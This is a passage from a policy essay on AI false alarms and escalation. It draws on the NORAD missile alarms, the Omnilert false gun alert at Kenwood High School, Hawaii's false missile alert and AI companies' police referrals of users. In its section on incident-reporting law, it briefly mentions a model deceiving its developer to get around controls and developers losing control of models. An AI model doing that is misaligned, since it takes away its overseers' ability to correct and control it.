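But even if Brown's account is accurate, it is less comforting than he suggested. The officers could correct NORAD's computers because the satellites and radars were working and showed no attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these alarms, points out that they could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a political crisis. In March 1980, Soviet forces on a training exercise did launch missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one took in Alaska,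 Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that it took five minutes to establish that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. If NORAD's computers had shown a false attack during those five minutes, the satellites would have seemed to confirm it.

The June error was also unusually easy to spot. Two of the three observations that exposed it were that the attack pattern made no sense and that the screens disagreed. These would have helped much less in November, when the false attack was a realistic simulation that appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. The officers had to rely mainly on the sensors that time, and Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not immediately see that the display was false. A false warning from a language model will usually resemble the November alarm, because the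 model writes a coherent story and can send everyone the same one.

Six minutes is also a long time when a president may have only three to seven minutes to decide. According to Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to say that about 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 9, 1979, but the details fit June 3, 1980, better, because that alarm came in the middle of the night, lasted half an hour and filled the screens with 2s.

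Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognized the June data as false. Their one serious doubt was whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The June alarms did not test this, because no real attack followed. Brown had a similar worry that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

### How to arrange the stages

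An organization that handles AI alerts can borrow the main idea: let junior staff take minor, reversible steps at once, and reserve disruptive or permanent ones for people with more authority and better evidence. When a school camera reports a gun, for example, a guard could look at the picture and lock an outer door without asking anyone. The head teacher would decide whether to order a lockdown, because that would frighten hundreds of children. If the guard had to ask the head teacher before locking a door, the school would lose the quick first response that stages are meant to allow.

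Convening a conference should not by itself trigger an action. On June 3 the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the alarm, but the conference was also the signal for a plane in Hawaii to take off. Afterwards the Joint Chiefs of Staff redefined the conferences. An organization can avoid this problem by recording separately who has joined a discussion and what those people have ordered. If asking for senior advice sets off a response staff don't want, they may hesitate to ask.

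Hart and Goldwater also recommended that one command judge whether the country is under attack and another respond. Everyone they asked agreed, but they found almost no formal study of the question and called the conclusion intuitive. The events of June 3 give it some support. SAC had good reason to act on weak evidence because it could lose its bombers if it waited, while NORAD had no bombers to lose and was free to consider only whether the sensors had detected anything.

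The arrangement depends on two conditions. First, those who assess a warning and those who respond to it need the same evidence. In June, the false missiles appeared only on the screens of the commands that had to respond, not on those of the command that had to assess them. Second, those who respond must be free to take minor steps before the assessment is complete. Otherwise a wrong assessment delays the response too, as it did in Israel in 1973. A hospital could similarly let a nurse draw blood for tests while a doctor is still deciding whether a sepsis alert is right.

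Escalating in stages also takes time. The Pentagon's screen showed its first false missile 12 minutes after SAC's did, and a real missile from a submarine might have landed by then. Where harm can come that quickly, the people who receive the first alert need permission to take every reversible step on their own.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Laws on AI now also use stages, setting different deadlines for reporting different kinds of incident to the authorities. As enacted, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and 24 hours if there is an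 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadlines sensibly get shorter as the harm gets worse, but most start only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU law also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The missile conferences, by contrast, began as soon as a sensor picked up something suspicious. One provision of SB 53 similarly covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, whether or not anyone is hurt.

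Gomez and colleagues propose eight tests for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The tests sort incidents into those that require countries to coordinate, those that call for an alert to other countries, and those that need neither. Three kinds of event automatically belong to the first group, even if nobody has been harmed yet: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, an AI developer may see that its model has helped somebody with a weapon,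 but not what that person does next.

The researchers applied the tests to ten incidents. Under the tests, five needed international coordination, including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two called for an alert and three for no action. Incidents with a clear beginning and cause were easy to classify. Harms that build up were harder, such as the nonconsensual sexualized images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might not count as severe, so one test is applied to incidents with the same cause as a group.

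The grouping did not fully solve the problem. To reach the top group by this route, an incident needs a severity of at least four out of five. When Gomez and colleagues used scales with defined quantities, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm linked to chatbots scored above three in any category. They classified both as needing coordination anyway, so the result depended on their judgment as well as the tests. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and ten incidents are too few to show how often the tests would raise a false alarm.

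Some harms also have no starting point. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm that went off whenever such harm existed would sound constantly, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise above an agreed level. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common or severe the harm is. This would require companies to define the harms the same way and measure them continuously, which they don't yet do.

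Gomez and colleagues would also send out an alert after a near miss that reveals a weakness other systems may have. They found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. NORAD had a near miss on May 28, 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The officers recognized the error at once and took no action, and NORAD began to look for the cause. It still had not found the faulty chip six days later, when the bomber crews started their engines.

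## Cancelling a false alarm

On June 3, 1980, a command plane in Hawaii took off because of a missile warning that NORAD's commander had already declared false. After an alert is found to be false, someone still has to tell the people acting on it. Software can send an alert to many people in seconds, and they may pass it on to others, but a correction usually has to wait until someone has written it and worked out who needs it.

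### Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Taki Allen, then 16, had a bag of Doritos. The county's school cameras use gun-detection software from the company Omnilert, which took something in Allen's hand for a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

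| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department look at the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

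Human review identified the false alarm in two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. The description had also become more certain as the warning was relayed, changing from an object that might be a gun to a person with a weapon.

Under the school system's rules, only its safety department decides whether an alert is real and whether to notify the police. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes." According to The Baltimore Banner, an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing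 the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

School officials said principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general couldn't verify this because the school system provided no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training, so the principal may not have known that the alert required no action. But even a well-trained principal would find it hard to look at a picture of a possible gun at their own school and do nothing. Under the ISA-18.2 alarm standard, the principal's copy of the alert would have gone in a log.

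The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring service removes 96% of what the software flags before a school sees anything. At those rates, of every 2,500 objects the software flags, about 100 reach the schools and fewer than one needs the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false alarms in the strict sense. Still, an alert in Baltimore County normally ends with the response being called off. If one cancellation in 1,000 fails to reach somebody who then acts on the alert, a system with thousands of alerts will have several such failures.

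### The lawsuit and the question of bias

The four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials on November 17, 2026. No court has yet ruled on their allegations. The complaint alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error before the alert reached the school, according to a summary in *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers. It also alleges that the principal did not try to check whether the alert was still active, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). That allegation is hard to reconcile with the principal's account of trying to contact safety staff, unless that attempt came after the call to the school's police officer.

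The principal allegedly sent that officer a screenshot of the video, and the officer forwarded it to the police department. If so, several people saw the evidence that safety staff had recognized as harmless, and none of them stopped the response, perhaps because the alert had already labelled the object a gun. The complaint says six police cars were at the school by 7:21 p.m., two minutes before the first officer arrived according to the school system's timeline. It says officers, many with guns drawn, forced the teenagers to the ground, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running, because "that would have been a real problem."

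The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), adds that the system's alert to the school gave a 90% probability of a gun. One alert can't show whether the software's scores are calibrated. But if it routinely gives such scores when fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, the number would mislead a principal deciding whether to call the police.

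According to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), Omnilert apologized to the students and their families and said that what happened to them should not have happened. It defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, saying that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that "everyone who received it was notified." That may be true, but a person studying an enlarged photograph can miss a cancellation sent to their phone. The school system would not comment on the lawsuit. In 2025 it said that the software worked as intended, and it later accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained administrators and police.

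The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software singled out students of color, and found that it "did not show any bias" in this case. According to the report, the software does not consider race or gender, and it reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the chip bag. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes racial bias played a part. He is skeptical of the technology's use on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and questions whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white.

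The finding doesn't fully answer either objection. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it judges dark-skinned hands less accurately in poor light. Checking this would require comparing false alarms across students with different skin colors. The principal's decision is a separate matter that examining the software can't settle.

### Hawaii's missile alert

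Officials in Hawaii discovered their mistake almost as quickly on January 13, 2018, but took much longer to correct it. During a shift change at the state's emergency management agency, staff began a missile drill with a recorded message. The message included "exercise" three times but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL," according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), Senate committee testimony from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The officer responsible for sending alerts believed the attack was real. No second person had to approve the alert, and the day supervisor, who had misunderstood which shift would run the drill, was not in the room.

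Phones and television stations across the state then carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The times below come from MPR News (2018), a statement from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) and the FCC's investigation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The agency sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The head of Hawaii's National Guard confirms with the US Pacific Command that there was no launch |
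| 8:13 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter and Facebook that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who didn't know his Twitter password, shares the post |
| 8:30 | FEMA, the federal emergency agency, confirms which type of message to use for a correction |
| 8:31 | A supervisor begins to prepare the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones and broadcasters |

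The cancellation at 8:13 only stopped the system from sending the alert to phones that had not yet received it, such as those that had been off. It did not notify the people already taking shelter. "Cancelling" can mean withdrawing an alert or telling people that it was false, and an organization that has only withdrawn the alert may think it has finished.

Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, 35 of them after the state had confirmed that there was no missile. Deciding how to send a correction took about 20 minutes, and preparing and sending it took another 14. The state agency's checklist for the drill had no instructions for correcting a false alert. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a public-safety communications group's account of the investigation, calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's small staff, none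 of whom reported using the priority phone services available to them. But the FCC did not find that busy networks had kept the staff from reaching FEMA or the state and local authorities. It concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

The delay prolonged the fear and made it harder to get emergency help. Many calls to 911 failed to connect, so someone having a heart attack that morning might not have been able to get an ambulance.

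The agency has since required two people to approve both tests and real alerts, put supervisors in charge of drills and suspended its missile drills. It also wrote templates for corrections and asked its software supplier for improvements. McGinnis testified that a second approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer thought the attack was real. The templates address the delay in sending a correction, since nobody would have to write one from scratch.

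The FCC recommended that agencies send a correction over the same systems as the false alert. Its *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2018) proposed that each state's emergency alert plan include procedures for doing so. The same document explains that one route isn't enough because some phones in Hawaii received neither the alert nor the correction. Wireless companies listed poor reception among the possible reasons. A phone on a 3G network could not receive an emergency message until any call in progress ended. After a missile warning, many people will be on the phone to their families, which would delay the correction for those who most need it.

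### An earthquake that never happened

The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, which detects the first movements of an earthquake and tries to warn people before the stronger shaking reaches them. They may have only seconds, so software must issue the alert without waiting for a human review like the one that took two minutes at Kenwood.

At 8:06 a.m. on December 4, 2025, people received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the preliminary causes to five seismometer stations near the California border. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data-processing centres, so they were not independent of one another. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The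 software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), the alert reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, and emergency managers were confused. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the first time the system had sent an alert for an entirely false event because of a problem in the field. USGS quickly cancelled the warning.

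The cancellation that USGS posted on X, which 2 News Nevada (2025) reproduces, was well written. It identified the alerts by delivery time, stated that there had been no earthquake near Carson City and promised more information. But a post on X reaches only people who see it there, whereas the alerts had gone out through the federal wireless system, the MyShake app and phones' operating systems. The entry for the supposed earthquake also disappeared from the USGS website. Someone who then looked it up would have found nothing, as they might if USGS had not yet posted a real earthquake. Keeping the entry and marking it "false alert" would have been clearer.

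A slow correction probably matters less for earthquakes than for missiles, because people nearby can tell that something was wrong with the warning if the ground doesn't shake within a minute or two. A correction has to arrive quickly when people can't check the warning themselves. Hawaii's residents couldn't see that no missile was coming, and a police officer on the way to a school can't see that a student is holding chips.

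USGS is changing how its software recognizes false signals while keeping its warnings fast enough to be useful. Automatic systems could also send their own corrections. Data from other stations keep arriving after an alert, so if those stations detect no shaking, the software could withdraw the alert and notify recipients.

### Rules for cancelling an alert

**One person on each shift should have the authority and the duty to cancel a false alert.** That person should be able to send a correction without asking permission, and should remain responsible until the people who might act on the alert know it is false. At Kenwood, three people cancelled the alert, but the timeline shows nobody following up with the principal.

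A mistaken cancellation can be worse than a false alarm, because it may bring people out of shelter during a real attack. When the danger is grave, the person in charge should get a quick second opinion, as Hawaii officials did by contacting the Pacific Command within about three minutes of the alert. Further approvals only add delay once the evidence is clear.

**A cancellation should go by the same route to everyone who got the alert.** Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 notice it is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so more often than not at least one person will still believe the alert after ten minutes. With five recipients, the chance that all notice rises to 77%.

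The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts. A shorter list would help, as long as enough people remain on it to respond at any hour. The system could also ask each recipient to confirm reading the cancellation, and the person in charge could phone those who haven't. Anyone who passed the alert on should also pass on the correction, because only they know whom they told.

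**An alert should show its own status.** A separate text message about a cancellation is easy to miss, so the word "CANCELLED" should appear across the picture and stay there when someone enlarges it. The inspector general recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. This will help only if the app keeps the status visible. Staff should also forward a link to the live alert instead of a screenshot, because a screenshot won't update when the alert is cancelled.

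**Anyone calling the police about an alert should check its status first.** The principal called 11 minutes after the alert was cancelled, and checking its current status would have shown that no call was needed. The dispatcher should check too. According to Omnilert, all 15 recipients, ten of whom worked for the police, had been notified of the cancellation, yet the department still sent officers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and that responding officers be told when a call began with an AI alert.

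During a real shooting, people could die because of even a short delay. If the alert's status isn't available within seconds, the dispatcher should send officers, tell them the alert is unverified and keep checking while they drive. The dispatcher can still call them off by radio, at least until they reach the students.

The lawyers would also require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That makes sense when someone is rechecking the same picture, but it would be dangerous if it stopped a teacher who sees a gun in a corridor from calling for help. New evidence should start a new alert without the reviewers' agreement.

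**The correction should be written in advance.** It should identify the alert, state what the check found and tell people what to do next. For Kenwood it might have read: "FALSE ALARM. We have cancelled the 7:04 p.m. gun alert from Kenwood High School. The picture shows no gun. Do not call the police about this alert. If you have already called them, call back now." The message doesn't claim that there is no gun at the school, because the reviewers checked only the picture. An explanation of the error can come later, so that investigating it doesn't delay the correction.

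Staff need to practise cancelling alerts as well as sending them. Baltimore County's schools promised reminders in their annual safety training, and the inspector general recommended training twice a year. A useful exercise would be to send a clearly marked test alert, cancel it two minutes later, and five minutes after that ask every recipient whether the alert is still active.

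## When a company should report a user to the police

Police went to Kenwood High School over an alert that three people had already cancelled. In the case of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, staff at an AI company banned a user over an alert, but nobody told the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. The attacker was a former pupil who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's safety team had already flagged the conversations, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*.

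OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police.

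The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. A threshold based on imminence suits an emergency call about something that may happen that night, but works badly for somebody whose plans take months to form.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation, because a user may be close to violence without mentioning any of these. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. But the test is still an "imminent and credible risk". For that account to meet it, either "imminent" now covers an attack eight months away, or reviewers accept much weaker evidence that an attack is near. In either case, OpenAI would also refer users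 who will never hurt anyone, and it has not published an estimate of how many.

O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have begun to relax its criteria before the shooting. She does not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. An organization that lowers a threshold should recheck its old cases against the new one, starting with those that came closest to meeting the old one. OpenAI would have had few such cases compared with the number of new alerts each day, and this account might have been one of them.

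After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that they had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. A ban stops someone from using the tool, but it also means the company can't see what they do next unless they come back under a name it recognizes. If the company bans a user who seems dangerous and doesn't refer them to the police, nobody is watching that user.

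Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said afterwards that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how officers saw the household or just led to another visit.

### OpenAI's process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes what happens to a conversation that looks dangerous.

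1. Automated systems examine what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognizes copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. OpenAI limits what the reviewer can see about the user.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, gives it a low priority, finds a violation or sends it on for more detailed review.
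4. If the violation deserves a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Only a limited number get this far.
6. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

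This order is sensible because the reviewer at the second step reads more than the sentence that set off the alert. But the post gives no time limit for any step and doesn't include the structured criteria.

OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can look in the teenager's bedroom, which a reviewer cannot do. In April the company was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive notifications. These steps resemble the lower-level missile-warning conferences. A company that can only ban users or report them to the police will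 report them too rarely or too often.

### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests or charges, and no count of the users or conversations that led to the referrals.

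The number of users a company refers to the police is compatible with almost any level of performance unless the company also reports how many of them were planning violence and how many real plotters it dismissed. One company might refer 200 users, 150 of whom are planning violence, and dismiss five other real plotters, while another refers 200 users, five of whom are planning violence, and dismisses 150 real plotters. Both could announce that they had referred 200 users. A rise in referrals would also be ambiguous, because it could come from more threats, more users, a better detector or a lower threshold.

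The 200 referrals could still be well worth making. In the earlier invented example, the cost rule justified a police visit when the chance of a real threat was above 4.8%, so about ten real threats among the 200 would be enough. OpenAI's reviewers may do far better than that. To show it, the company would have to publish how many alerts its staff reviewed, how many they referred and what the police found.

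OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. For two months he had allegedly written to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days, and he left custody on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

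Counting back 54 days puts his detention around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it isn't one of the 200. It may still be a good example of a referral. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that he and ChatGPT were writing a story, or that ChatGPT had repeatedly tried to talk him out of a real plan.

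OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed to publishing how many referrals it makes to police in each country or the outcomes of those referrals.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has published no comparable count, but police reports and court records have revealed some of its referrals. The first came in August 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user told the newspaper that he had been joking. By September 4, police had neither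 arrested nor charged him.

Anthropic said its safeguards had worked as intended, but more than three days is a long time if the company believed that a man with a rifle was about to use it. Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, notes that the Standard also reported that Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy. Officers therefore had only the company's summary of an alleged threat and nothing to check it against. A company that reports a conversation to the police as dangerous should hand over the relevant part, including the model's replies, or tell them how to obtain it quickly through a court.

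The second case has a clearer legal record. On September 26, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read and reported them, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge from September 30, with an arraignment set for November 2. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

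Florida law covers written threats to kill or carry out a mass shooting only if the writer sends or posts them in a way that lets another person view them, according to TechSpot. Someone writing to a chatbot may not expect a person to read the message, but prosecutors can respond that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police to prevent serious harm. If a court accepts this argument, the company's right to read a message would be part of what makes sending it a crime.

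Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August. Brinsa counted two referrals by Anthropic, so Downing's count may include another company's user. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes a further case, which appeared in December. Anthropic gave a man's messages and data to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters, and police in South Korea visited him and found no dangerous materials.

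In two of these three cases Anthropic was reporting a threat to itself. It had good reason to worry. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby when he said that an executive would be killed. But a company that is also the possible victim would suffer all the harm from a missed threat and little of the harm from a mistaken police visit, so it will tend to set its threshold for reporting too low. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic's security staff also track "persons of interest" over time and monitor protests. Reviewers who don't work for the security team should make these referrals, using the same criteria they would apply to a threat against a stranger.

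### Lives saved and people harmed

One reason to report a user is that attackers often tell someone what they intend to do. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson et al., 2021) found that 79 of 170 people who carried out such shootings between 1966 and 2019 had revealed their plans beforehand. Some people who would once have told a classmate may now tell a chatbot, and the company may then be the only one that knows. If the user has named a victim and a date, keeping quiet would be hard to defend.

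The same study can't show how many people talk about shootings and never commit one. That number is certainly much larger than the number who do, and mistaken reports harm these people. An armed police visit can go wrong, as nearly happened in the Kenwood case. Someone can lose a job over an arrest even if prosecutors drop the charge. The person typing may not own the account, may be under 18, or may be in a country whose police treat suspects badly.

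Privacy is a separate objection because it applies even to users the company never reports. To find a few threats, software has to examine everyone's conversations, and staff have to read thousands of harmless ones. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so these conversations may contain warning signs that nobody else sees. A company that loses its users' trust could miss that evidence.

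The loss would be worst among people in distress. Some people have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. If they expect a chatbot to report them to the police, they may stop describing those thoughts to it, even though it could have advised them to see a doctor. Nobody has published a good measure of this effect for chatbots. Companies could reduce it by telling users plainly what they report to the police, since "we report concrete plans to hurt somebody" frightens fewer people than a vague warning that nothing is private.

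A specific plan to harm a specific person, with a weapon at hand, meets any reasonable threshold for reporting. The decision is harder in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where staff are worried but can't point to a plan. In those cases, asking local police or a crisis team what they already know about the user could do more good than an immediate armed response.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar conflict since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

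In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, California's supreme court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, a therapist can meet this duty by warning the victim or telling the police. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other American states adopted their own versions, some of which allow a warning but don't require one.

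The principle that confidentiality gives way when the listener could prevent a death seems to fit AI companies, but their reviewers know less than a therapist would and have fewer ways to respond when they are unsure. A therapist has met the patient, knows the history and can ask what the patient meant. If still unsure, the therapist can arrange another appointment or consider admitting the patient to hospital. Reviewers at OpenAI have only a transcript, and they can't see whether the user was laughing.

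A therapist might have 50 patients and worry about one of them in a year. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, so a rule that leads a therapist to make one mistaken report to the police in a career could lead the company to make hundreds a month.

The therapist's duty is also narrower than people often assume. If the Tumbler Ridge user never named a victim, California's rule might not have required a therapist to act, whereas OpenAI's new criteria would lead to a referral. In Poddar's case, the police heard the warning and released him, so the referral did not save anyone. The court's emphasis on protecting the victim, rather than informing the authorities, is worth keeping in the comparison.

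Some evidence suggests that the duty has backfired. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients say less to their therapists, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate could easily be wrong, since it comes from one study of differences between states and many other things affect homicide rates, but lawmakers still can't assume that a stricter duty makes people safer.

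### What governments have done

Before Tumbler Ridge, the law in North America mostly allowed companies to report threats but did not require it. American federal law permits a provider to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

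Canada first responded to the shooting by summoning OpenAI to a meeting on February 24, where four ministers or their representatives pressed the company. O'Leary's letter two days later listed OpenAI's promises. The company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, direct people in distress to local help and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. It would also work with the government on its referral criteria and on transparency about its reports. The direct contacts are probably the most useful commitment, since passing a referral across a border through several agencies can add hours. The letter sets no penalty for breaking these commitments.

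In a case reported in September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting. Florida had sued them in June, alleging among other things that ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If such lawsuits succeed, they will work much like a fine for not reporting a user, even in places with no law on the subject.

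### Why penalties for silence produce useless reports

For decades, governments have imposed similar fines on banks that fail to report transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled the effects of increasing these fines.

In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and forms a judgment about how suspicious each one is. The government can't see that judgment, only whether the bank has filed a report. The bank therefore compares the cost of filing with the fine it might pay for keeping quiet, and files whenever:

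probability of a crime > cost of a report / fine

With no fine, the bank has little reason to monitor anyone. A moderate fine makes it report the transactions that worry it, so each report is informative. A very large fine makes it report nearly everything. The government then learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing, because the reports no longer show which cases the bank thinks matter.

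Suppose a report costs a company $50. If the fine is $50,000, the company reports any case with a probability above one in 1,000. Raising the fine to $850,000 lowers that threshold to about one in 17,000.

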